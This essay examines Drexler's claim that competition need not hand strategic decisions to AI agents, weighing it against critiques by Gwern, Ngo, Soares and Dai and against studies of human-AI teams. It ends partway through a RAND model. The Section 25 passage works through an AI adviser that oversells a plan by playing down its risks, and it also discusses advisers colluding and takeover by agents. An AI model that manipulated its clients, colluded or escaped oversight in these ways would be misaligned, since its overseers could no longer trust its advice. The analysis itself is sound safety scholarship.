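# Eric Drexler's argument that competition need not hand strategic decisions to AI

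## Why might competition push decisions onto AI agents?

Eric Drexler's argument concerns rival firms or states whose AI systems can make better decisions than their own people can. Many writers on AI risk expect such rivals to hand over one decision after another, because those who keep a person in the process will lose to those who don't. Drexler agrees about tactical decisions where delay means losing, such as guiding a missile. He disagrees about strategic decisions, the high-level choices of aims and plans. He argues that an AI system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer excellent options, and people could choose among them without falling behind. The economic case for handing decisions over is mostly about the competitive disadvantage of keeping a person involved, which is a separate question from whether that person still decides anything.

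### Drexler and the services model

Drexler is an engineer who became known for early work on molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build materials and machines with atomic precision. According to his *About the Author*, he later became a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects that closed in 2024, and now works at RAND Europe. While at the institute, he circulated a series of documents on advanced AI, which he gathered into one technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

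In his report, Drexler challenges the usual picture of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Writers on the subject had usually imagined a single general system that plans and acts across many domains in pursuit of its own goals. Drexler calls this an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), though "unified agent" is a plainer name. In the classic story, the unified agent rewrites itself until it surpasses everyone. Drexler thinks people borrowed this picture from an idealised model of a human decision maker because they had no advanced AI to look at. He focuses on how research and development produces AI systems and on the tasks those systems perform.

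Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is a growing set of task-focused services that together can do any task, including developing new services. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. His favourite example is translation. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described a translator that has superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human motivation but still only turns one string of characters into another. He also explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI, without suggesting that a single agent has all the abilities.

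CAIS includes AI agents, which choose and carry out actions themselves instead of only giving information or advice. A self-driving car is one example. Drexler accepts such agents as products that people order for particular jobs. An AI adviser, called an "oracle" or a "tool AI" in older texts, proposes and assesses options but leaves the choice to a person. Drexler wants advisers used for large, high-level decisions. He keeps this position in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, in which competing AI models draft plans and people choose among them with advice from AI systems.

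### The tool proposal and its critics

The idea that AI should advise while people act is older than CAIS. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute was working on how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals, and Karnofsky complained, among other things, that its staff had overlooked a simpler kind of AI.

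Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting or ignore the advice. He then described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then reports A in readable form, along with its likely consequences and the runners-up, while an agent executes A. He observed that programmers can separate the calculating from the executing in nearly all existing software, so they could have the intelligence without the action.

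If a tool differs from an agent only in its last step, anyone who wants an agent can supply that step. People had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He did not dispute the incentive, but replied that a programmer in that much of a hurry would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply the institute's theory of safe goals either. He argued that the remedy was security against such people. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it concedes the point to anyone who argues that competition will remove people from decisions.

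The drift toward agents doesn't require a reckless programmer either. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described it as routine office practice. The administrator writes a program that answers some question, lets it act once its answers have proved reliable, and finally leaves it running in the background with little supervision. These were small processes that the administrator already understood, so they are poor evidence about corporate or national strategy. But they do show that wanting time for other work can be enough of a motive, even without a rival.

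In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of proposals for handling advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) argued that whoever owns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, will be tempted to convert it into an agent, because an agent would advance the owner's goals more effectively and the conversion is fairly easy. Their first evidence that competition encourages this was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell too quickly for a person to vet each trade. They added that investors with longer horizons also gain from being quicker than their competitors, and that a program able to combine more sources of knowledge would trade better still. They therefore expected financial firms to quickly adopt most advances toward general AI.

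Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited military evidence. American planners wanted to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal act, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Operators of some missile-defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded from such cases that autonomous systems will come to dominate any broad domain that combines high stakes, an adversary and a need to act fast, and that once your opponents have delegated, you may have little choice but to follow. They also mentioned a motive less related to markets: someone near death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free a dangerous system for a small chance of rescue.

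The rule is plausible, but much of its plausibility depends on the need to act fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy list corporate management, fraud detection and warfare among the domains that could use all the intelligence available. But the cases they describe in detail are trades and incoming missiles. They give no example of a company that lost to a rival because its directors took a week to choose a plan.

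### Gwern's economic argument

The essayist Gwern makes the fullest case that competition pushes decisions onto AI agents, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern gives two arguments, and the economic one is that people are slow and make mistakes, so a competitor who replaces them with an agent will beat one who does not.

For slowness Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the improved part, and s the factor by which that part speeds up. Then

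overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). The part that nobody improved sets the ceiling. (Gwern says that perfecting a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The formula gives 1/0.9, so about 11%.)

Gwern's example is a trading algorithm with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. The overseer's half remains however fast the machine becomes, so the firm can never trade at more than twice its present speed. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the machine and one for the person. If engineers make the machine a hundred times faster, the firm decides in 1.01 seconds, a speedup of 1.98. A rival with the same machine and no overseer decides in 0.01 seconds, about a hundred times faster than the firm. Before the improvement, dropping the overseer would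 only have doubled the firm's speed. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to remove overseers to grow as AI gets better.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is about time. Delay becomes a competitive disadvantage only where being late loses money or battles, and high-frequency trading is about as pure a case of that as exists. The law can still apply to slow decisions. A review that takes up 1% of a project's time today will take up about half of it once everything else runs a hundred times faster, so a person who is not a bottleneck now may become one later.

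Besides speed, Gwern points to the declining value of human oversight. Human error now causes most airline accidents, and Gwern doubts that a pilot overseeing an autopilot makes flights safer on balance. The human contribution shrank similarly in chess played by teams of people and computers. People who rely on a machine also lose the skill to check it, like drivers who follow satellite navigation wherever it leads. At some point they introduce more errors than they correct. A competitor might then replace them even with an AI system that is worse in many respects, if it is much cheaper or faster.

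People who ask for directions want to arrive, and investors want money more than stock tips, so there is demand for agents that deliver the result instead of advice. Gwern cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that chose recommendations for their later effects on the viewer. The lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. This is a good example of a system that chooses actions outperforming one that predicts, but a weaker example of competition removing a person, since nobody at YouTube had been picking each viewer's next video by hand. Gwern grants that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing at once, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

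Gwern points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its suggestions redirect traffic across whole cities, while Google presumably keeps adjusting the product to increase its use. Google Maps gained this influence without anyone deciding to give it control of the roads. This raises doubts about whether people are still making the decisions, which would be a concern even if keeping them involved had no disadvantage.

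### Gwern's argument from intelligence

The other, more ambitious argument is that systems that can act will also be better at thinking. Gwern starts with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. It therefore has every option a tool has, so its best option is never worse than the tool's, and is better where action helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments.

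Gwern argues that AI agents outperform tool AIs because a learning system can benefit from making its own choices. It can choose which parts of an input to attend to, how long to keep computing, and which examples to train on. Suppose a system must find the point on a line where "no" turns into "yes", to within 1% of the line's length. It needs on the order of 100 labelled examples if they are drawn at random, but only seven if it picks each one, because it can then halve the remaining interval every time. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. Gwern's best-known case is the Go program AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict human moves, which is a tool's task, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that human games had never reached.

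Gwern's argument has held up well as a claim about how to build capable AI. It gives weaker support to the claim that people will lose control of decisions, because Gwern counts almost anything a system selects as an "action", including which example to study next. A system can make all of these selections and still give its conclusions to a board of directors to decide on. Drexler doesn't object to building AI this way. Asked at the 2018 talk whether his model was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning (training a whole system by rewarding what works), he said yes and called the method a technique for developing systems that then provide some service.

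The remaining argument is that agents learn by acting in the world. The proof compares a machine that may act with one that may not, but it leaves out the person who acts on the second machine's advice. That person can run experiments too, and Karnofsky had already suggested that a tool could report which further data would be useful and why. If the person follows good advice promptly, the same actions are taken and yield the same lessons. Any advantage the agent keeps comes from the person's delays and errors, so for decisions that people take on advice, the argument from intelligence largely reduces to the economic one.

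### What Drexler concedes

Gwern lists Drexler's report among the essay's links and describes it as predicting that narrow tool AI will win out economically. That description omits the fact that many of Drexler's services are agents. Drexler names no opponent in Section 27, which covers competition. Two sections later he calls the arguments for ceding strategic control "surprisingly weak", again without saying whose they are, and in the preface he admits he made little effort to credit ideas. Arguments like Sotala and Yampolskiy's were in circulation while he was writing, but it is unclear whether he had theirs or Gwern's in mind.

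Drexler accepts much of the opposing argument. In Section 27.2 he writes that when AI systems outperform people at making decisions, counting both speed and quality, "competitive situations will drive humans to implement AI-controlled decision ...". His only qualification is that the benefits of speed and quality, and the consequences of errors, will vary by application. He accepts that computers' faster responses bring real advantages for vehicles, defensive missiles and high-frequency trading, so he and Gwern agree on Gwern's example of a trading firm.

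The sentence in 27.2, however, makes no exception for important decisions, and it covers the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Read alone, it would also apply to a company whose AI system has better judgment than its directors, even without time pressure. Drexler therefore cannot rely only on the argument that strategic decisions are slow. He also has to show that the directors can benefit from the AI system's better judgment while keeping the decision.

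## How does Section 27 argue that people can keep strategic decisions?

Drexler's answer is that the directors can read the AI system's proposals and keep the decision by choosing one. In Section 27, which is barely two pages long, he mostly deals with the reasons a competitor might still have for cutting the directors out. Written out as premises, with the subsection each comes from, the argument runs:

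1. In fast exchanges delay loses, so competition favours direct AI control of tactical decisions (27.3).
2. Strategic plans guide action over long periods, so their quality matters more than how quickly leaders choose them (27.4).
3. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can instead suggest an excellent set of options (27.5).
4. Choosing among options need not be slow. A leader can pick quickly from a good menu, or approve a flexible plan in advance (27.6).
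5. Handing over higher and higher decisions adds risk for a shrinking benefit, so leaders will probably keep their authority (27.7).

Therefore competition gives leaders little incentive to hand over high-level strategic control as a matter of routine.

The premises fit together if you ask what a leader gains by handing over a decision. Let S be the gain from deciding faster, Q the gain from deciding better, and R the expected loss from the system choosing something the leader would not have wanted. Drexler uses no symbols, but on his reasoning handing over pays only if

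S + Q > R

In missile defence, S is enormous. For strategic decisions, Drexler argues that S is small (27.4 and 27.6), Q is small (27.5), and R is large (27.7).

Drexler's argument depends mostly on what he compares an AI system with. When he says in 27.2 that competition will drive people to adopt AI-controlled decisions, he is comparing the system with people who decide without it. In 27.5 he compares the same system with people who have its advice. An AI system might be far better than a board of directors but only slightly better than a board that has read its recommendations, so the two sections don't contradict each other.

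### Why strategy can be slow

Drexler separates strategy from tactics mainly by time. A strategic plan guides an army or a company for years, so a week spent choosing a five-year plan is about 0.4% of the time the plan covers.

But some important decisions are also urgent, and Drexler's example of how to handle them is American nuclear strategy. Officials have planned and revised it over decades, yet it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. They decide in peacetime which attacks would bring which responses, so if an attack comes, the response can begin within minutes without anyone having to invent a strategy.

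The example shows that slow deliberation and fast action are compatible, which is all Drexler uses it for. It is less informative about the step between them, when someone or something has to judge whether an attack is really under way. A false alarm could set off the same plan, so that judgment is high-stakes as well as urgent. By Drexler's test it would probably count as tactical, because delay means losing, though few people would call starting a nuclear war a tactical matter. He describes strategic decisions as having higher stakes and less urgency, as if the two went together. When they don't, a state could keep its strategy in human hands and still let a machine make the decision that people care about most.

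Drexler thinks unforeseen events will rarely call for a large strategic rethink at superhuman speed, particularly if leaders have been taking excellent advice all along. If one does, a leader short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and choose by gut feeling. Leaders could also approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

The claim about rarity is a guess, and rivals with equally good advisers would presumably look for ways to surprise each other. The argument for a gut choice is more convincing, at least on speed, because people can pick from a short list in seconds. Approving flexibility in advance is closer to a concession, because if the flexible part of the plan covers strategic choices, people have agreed beforehand to let an AI system make them in an emergency.

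### Why good decisions imply good options

A system that can make strategic decisions can offer options instead with almost no change. It lists the plan it would have chosen alongside others and marks it as its first choice. A leader who always takes the first choice gets the same result as if the system had decided alone, apart from the time spent reading. A leader who sometimes picks another plan loses at most the difference in value between the best and worst plans on the list. If the plans are worth 100, 97 and 94, picking the worst loses 6% of the best plan's value.

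Drexler doubts that a single score like this will usually exist. Plans differ in cost, benefit and risk, and people may be unsure how they want to trade these off. He therefore suggests using Pareto criteria to discard any plan that is worse than another on at least one count and no better on the rest, then showing the leader the plans that remain. Suppose a firm can enter a new market for $50 million with a 10% risk of failure, for $80 million with a 4% risk, or for $90 million with a 6% risk. The $90 million plan is discarded because the $80 million plan is cheaper and safer. The choice between the $50 million and $80 million plans depends on how much the owners mind risk.

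The owners can state that preference, while an AI agent acting alone would have to guess it. Their involvement therefore improves the decision, and Q might even be negative. Drexler makes a similar point about engineering in Section 26, where he calls human oversight a source of value because design is meant to give people what they want. The point is weaker when a choice depends on facts. If one plan is best on every count, the Pareto list has one entry, and the leader can only accept or refuse it.

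Drexler adds that leaders normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so they need not keep to a poor choice for the whole plan.

### Why leaders would keep their authority

In 27.7, Drexler argues that handing over ever more important decisions brings growing risks and benefits that end up slight, unless people are highly confident that AI systems will consistently choose as they would want. If leaders came to trust the systems completely, the risk R would fall toward zero, and even a small gain in speed or quality would be a reason to hand decisions over. This part of the argument therefore gets weaker as AI systems become more reliable.

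Drexler also predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them. This is believable of chief executives and heads of state, but it concerns their wishes rather than competition. If keeping a person in charge put a firm at a serious disadvantage, its chief executive could refuse to step aside and the firm would still lose. The argument therefore still depends on the premises about speed and quality being true.

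### How far the conclusion goes

Drexler concludes that "substantial incentives for routine relinquishment of high-level strategic control seem unlikely". This does not rule out small incentives, handing over control in an emergency, or AI control of everything below the highest level. His claim that leaders can keep their authority without "necessarily" sacrificing competitiveness is also qualified. He also accepts that unified agents are possible, saying in Section 29 that a world with comprehensive AI services could build them unless someone imposed limits.

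In Section 29.5, Drexler applies the argument to security against such agents. He imagines that people already have superintelligent services when a dangerous unified agent appears. Tactical responses may have to be superhumanly fast, but he thinks people could still choose among strategies at a human pace. His main reason is that defenders could give their security systems arbitrarily large advantages in resources, including strategic analysis, intelligence gathering and equipment in the field, and could act early to prevent threats.

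This is a new reason why slowness might be acceptable, since a defender with a big enough lead can give some of it up. It applies to a well-prepared world facing a single dangerous newcomer, but not to two evenly matched states, because they can't both have a large advantage over each other. For them, Drexler has to rely on the argument in Section 27.

### Advice without a sales pitch

A leader who picks from a menu depends on the adviser's description of each option. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, written in 2017, already includes the argument about competition that appears in the 2019 report. It lists people's ability to evaluate strategic decisions among the reasons they could keep making them. Its author was "fairly sceptical" of the argument but gave no reasons. In the 2019 version, Drexler relies instead on the options being excellent, and he refers readers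 to Section 25 for why an adviser need not push people toward a particular option.

In Section 25, Drexler says that developers could train an adviser to maximise either the results its advice produces or the results its advice would produce if the client accepted it. Suppose a plan is worth v if the client adopts it and nothing otherwise, and the chance that the client adopts it is a. The first adviser maximises a × v, and the second maximises v alone.

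Suppose plan A is worth 10 and the client accepts it half the time, while plan B is worth 8 and the client accepts it 90% of the time. The adviser could also oversell A, say by playing down its risks, and raise the chance that the client accepts it to 95%.

| | Plan A | Plan A, oversold | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if adopted (v) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of acceptance (a) | 50% | 95% | 90% |
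| Score for results (a × v) | 5 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Score given acceptance (v) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The adviser trained for results recommends B if it has to be honest, but it scores higher by overselling A if it can mislead the client. The adviser trained for results given that the client accepts recommends A and gains nothing from overselling it, because it scores 10 either way.

If the adviser can present only one plan, honesty leaves the client worse off, with an average of 5 from A compared with 7.2 from B. Offering both plans avoids this. If a client who turns down A still accepts B 90% of the time, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 8, or 8.6. So Drexler has a good reason to combine this kind of training with a menu of plans.

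The training does not rule out plans that manipulate people after the client adopts them. For example, a plan C, worth 12 in profit, might have a company let an AI system mislead its customers. The adviser trained for results given acceptance would rank C above A, because the deception happens after acceptance and adds to the value. Drexler acknowledges in a parenthesis that keeping out options that meet an objective in a perverse way depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. The client would have to notice the deception in C or have another system that does.

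Plans that come up for review raise a further difficulty, which Drexler doesn't work through. Suppose plan A yields its 10 only if the client renews it at two later reviews, with an 80% chance each time. Once the client has accepted it, A has an expected value of 10 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4, and an adviser trained on that figure could gain up to 3.6 by influencing the reviews. Developers could assume the later renewals as well as the initial acceptance, but the adviser would then ignore the chance that the client abandons the plan halfway, which a good adviser ought to mention. This matters especially for strategy, because Drexler relies on leaders revising their plans.

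Even where the method works, it shows only that developers could build a neutral adviser. Drexler warns that competition may favour seductive advisers.

### How Drexler has restated the view

In *The Open Agency Model*, published in February 2023, Drexler adapted the idea to large language models. An open agency divides work among separate roles. Several generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce different plans, most of which go unused. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. Task-focused agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and independent monitoring guides revisions. A single very capable model could fill any or all of these roles, so the proposal doesn't require AI to remain a collection of narrow systems.

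Drexler still separates tactics from strategy here, but by kind of task. He leaves driving and board games, with their fast decision cycles, to single agents. He recommends open agencies for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which takes many skills coordinated over time. For that work he now makes a stronger claim than in 2019, when he argued that separating the strategic choice would sacrifice little. He now also argues that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would be a disadvantage in itself. He bases this on how such tasks and their lines of accountability are organised, and offers no measured comparison. He also expects that dangerous agents may emerge anyway, and that containing them may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

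Later in 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He skipped Sections 26 to 37 as outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise, so he did not revisit Section 27's claim about competition. He did cover Section 25, saying that its scenarios had not yet occurred and that diverse advisers that don't collude could be valuable.

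He developed that last point in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which states that choosing plans is a task for people, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems and discuss the options. If those systems colluded, a leader would learn nothing by comparing them. Drexler argues that collusion becomes difficult when there are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, when they can communicate only through limited channels, and when a single defector is enough to expose the rest. A leader who can't judge a plan unaided can then at least see whether rival advisers dispute it, although the advisers may all miss the same flaws.

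The most recent version of the argument is *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Clark presented as a newly published paper in January 2026 (*Import AI 441*). Drexler compares the arrangement to how institutions already handle large projects. Planning teams produce alternatives, decision makers choose, and operating units carry out bounded tasks. Spacecraft reach the Moon this way even though no single person understands everything involved. The comparison is useful because leaders in such institutions don't have to follow every detail of a plan they approve.

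Outside Section 27, Drexler also gives rivals a reason to compete less fiercely. He argues that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, securing that growth would matter much more than getting a bigger share of the total. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. A state that now has half of all resources would gain ln(1000), or about 6.9 units of utility, by keeping its half through a thousandfold expansion. Raising its share from 50% to 90% would add only ln(1.8), or about 0.6. If trying for the larger share could leave the state with only what it has now, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 8%.

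On these assumptions, a state has little reason to gamble heavily on dominance. But the assumptions don't cover a long series of small contests in which each rival fears falling slightly behind. Drexler accepts that abundance will not end competition, and in *AI Prospects*, the introduction to the same series of essays, he grants that competition narrows the choices available in the near term.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to these essays, describes them as maps of what people could build, not predictions. It also lists when people would want agents despite having powerful alternatives as a question that Drexler says little about. In 2019, however, he predicted that senior decision makers would likely keep their authority. In the 2026 essay, Drexler writes that "predictions and odds are for spectators", describes how people could choose among AI-made plans, and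 refers readers to the 2019 report in a footnote. His case that competition would allow such an arrangement to last still depends mostly on the two pages of Section 27.

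## What would a competitor lose by using AI only as an adviser?

In Section 27, Drexler assumes that the advice is as good as any plan a rival's AI could produce. If the AI services he describes turned out to be less capable than a unified agent, a firm that relied on them would fall behind even if its directors chose instantly and always chose well. Several of his critics expect services to lose to unified agents for this reason.

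### Would services lose to unified agents?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that services would stay ahead. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

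Ngo thinks many tasks don't split neatly into parts. While writing his critique, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He thinks a general system might still have modules, but that engineers who insist on modules they can understand will lose to those who train the whole system end to end and let training determine its structure. He saw this already happening on simpler tasks. He also pointed out that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in a system that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

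Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name, posed a similar dilemma in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued that if engineers split AI into separate services, either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the problem of controlling its goals. He added that somebody's undivided system would improve rapidly and end the world before people with separate services could prevent it. Soares presented the dilemma as a conversation with an imaginary Drexler, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals he discussed.

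Drexler replied in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that Soares had confused the services model, which puts no limit on how intelligent a service can be, with Drexler's separate argument about collusion. If Drexler is right, services could be capable enough to matter. A very capable service might have dangerous goals, but so might a rival's unified agent, so this risk is not a competitive disadvantage. Soares's claim about timing does concern competition, and it depends on his view that AI abilities will at some point improve very suddenly.

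Drexler claims that unified agents offer no compelling value over services. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that many people would find the chance to take over the world before anyone had built defences compelling enough. If utility is logarithmic, as Drexler assumes, the temptation is greatest for those who have little. A group that raised its share of the world's resources from 1% to 90% would gain 4.5 units of utility, or ln(90). It should therefore accept a chance of failure of up to 39%, compared with about 8% for a state that starts with half.

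Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report, guessed that Drexler would deny that such an agent could take over, because it wouldn't be much more capable than everyone else's services. Dai pointed out that Drexler still spends a section on defending the world against agents. He also suggested that someone could build one quickly by connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans. Shah answered that people could inspect the plans passed between them. Dai thought someone in a hurry would strip out whatever made the plans readable. Shah eventually agreed that Drexler's arguments on this point weren't strong enough to convince everyone. He himself expected services to come first and well-integrated systems to gradually replace them as computing power and data increased.

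Drexler replied to Shah that integrated agents look simpler and more efficient only because people picture them as an opaque box and forget the machinery inside. In his 2023 review, he accepted that language models show how a single system can have very broad abilities. This considerably weakens his argument that a general agent would be more complex than services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also thought people would probably develop general agents even though services had made them less valuable.

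In his recent essay, Drexler writes that AI has continued to develop in the direction he described. Systems with many components have become dominant, he says, and "agentic" software mostly organises work on particular tasks instead of pursuing its own goals. This is his own account, and his source for the first claim dates from February 2024. Even if he is right, a single general model can fill many of the roles in such a system, as in his open agencies. Developers then build the shared abilities once, as Ngo expected, but use them for bounded tasks, as Drexler expected.

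Most of this criticism doesn't affect the argument in Section 27.5 of Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, which applies to any system that can make excellent decisions, however developers build it. A firm could train one large model end to end and ask it for three plans to choose from. If unified systems are better planners, they are better advisers too. Even someone who built one to gain dominance, as Dai fears, could still choose the strategy themselves. If two competing firms can use the same model, how much a firm loses by leaving decisions to its directors depends mainly on how slowly and how badly they decide.

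### The cost of waiting and choosing

Suppose a company's AI system needs 87 days to study the market and draft plans, and the board needs three days to choose one. A rival that lets its system choose saves three days in every 90, or about 3%. If better AI cuts the 87 days to one, the rival can change its strategy daily, but the company can do so only every four days. The arithmetic is the same as in Gwern's example of a trading firm.

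The rival gains only if changing strategy every day is useful. A company that opens shops in a new city can't tell after one day whether that was a good idea, and if it reconsidered every morning it would mostly be reacting to noise. How often to revise a strategy depends on how quickly results come in, and faster drafting doesn't change that. But Drexler expects AI to speed up production, deployment and adaptation as well as design. If he is right, results will come in sooner, and boards will have less time for decisions that they don't have to rush now.

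A board could respond by choosing faster, as Drexler suggests. If drafting takes a day, an hour spent picking from a menu adds about 4%, close to the original 3%. The directors will probably choose less carefully, but the menu limits their loss. Suppose it contains plans worth 100, 97 and 95. Directors who can't tell which is best and pick at random would get 97.3 on average, 2.7 less than the best plan.

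How much a 2.7% gap in plan quality matters depends on the contest. Suppose one firm picks a plan at random and its rival always uses the best one. If they divide a market in proportion to the quality of their plans, the first firm gets 49.3% instead of half. If the better plan wins the whole contract, the first firm loses two times out of three and ties the rest. Small losses can also compound. A firm that falls 2.7% further behind in every cycle is about 24% behind after ten cycles, which takes two and a half years with 90-day cycles but ten days with daily ones.

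These figures also assume that the other plans are nearly as good as the best one. In some chess positions only one move avoids defeat, and a player who picked at random from a program's top three would soon lose. A plan may also be good for reasons that no board of directors could follow. An AI agent could carry out such a plan, while an adviser would have to leave it out of the options or ask the directors to take it on trust.

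### Fast decisions in war

The case for removing people is stronger in war. Military planners often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. The side that gets through it faster can act again before its opponent has responded to the last move. If two states have equally intelligent AI, speed and coordination are the main advantages left. A single agent that sees every front at once may be better at both than a set of advisers and commanders. Each state also has to match the other's automation, as Sotala and Yampolskiy argued, and neither has an obvious place to stop.

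This is convincing for drone swarms, where Drexler already accepts AI control, but less so for choosing whom to fight and what for. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that neither intelligence nor speed wins wars as easily as people imagine. Armies try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between a northern and a southern route, a defender with troops for only one route will guess wrong half the time, however clever it is.

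Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had worked out the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI system might have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

Speed also helps less than it first appears to, because opponents find countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Each side tries to counter any weapon that gives the other an advantage, so an army's effectiveness depends partly on how quickly it can replace its losses. Winning battles may not bring political success either. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. A state that has to wait for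 factory production and political change abroad can often give its leaders a few days to choose a strategy.

Weisiger mostly compares armies that have very advanced AI with armies that don't. The gap should be smaller if both armies have the same AI and one leaves strategy to people. He thinks AI is most likely to far outperform people in cyberattacks, but existing precautions, such as keeping critical systems disconnected from networks, would limit the damage. A defender who can't predict an attack still benefits from reacting quickly once it starts, which is a reason to automate the response, but Drexler would call that response tactical.

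### Do people improve on a stronger AI?

Ngo expects that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice will become redundant. Gwern's example of chess teams suggests how this could happen, since the human partner contributed less as programs improved. Experiments on other tasks suggest the same.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better party's scores.

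The same researchers had found this pattern in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the earlier analysis, combinations of a person and an AI had a g of 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of the two. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was stronger, but the combination beat both when the person was stronger. The overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, possibly because newer AI was easier to work with, but the 2026 results don't support that explanation.

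*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. This partly supports Drexler, because the AI's lead was 18 points over unaided people but only 4 over people who had its help. People with the AI still did worse than the AI alone because they were poor at judging when to trust it and when to trust themselves.

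The evidence is also discouraging for problems unfamiliar to the AI, where human judgment might be expected to help most. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data in three difficult tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On work within the AI's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a task just beyond its abilities, where a firm would most want its people to catch the AI's mistakes, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it.

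It is uncertain how much of this applies to a board choosing a strategy. The experiments score performance against a fixed standard, so people get no credit for knowing what they want, which is where Drexler expects them to add the most. A yes-or-no question also has no second-best answer that is nearly as good as the best, so every wrong override counts as a full error. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This favours Drexler's arrangement, in which AI drafts plans and people choose among them. But they treat the finding as exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

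### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

At the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimated how much growth an economy would lose by using AI only as a tool. He modelled two extremes from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can also replace them, and their numbers can grow with computing power. The equations for output are

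Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

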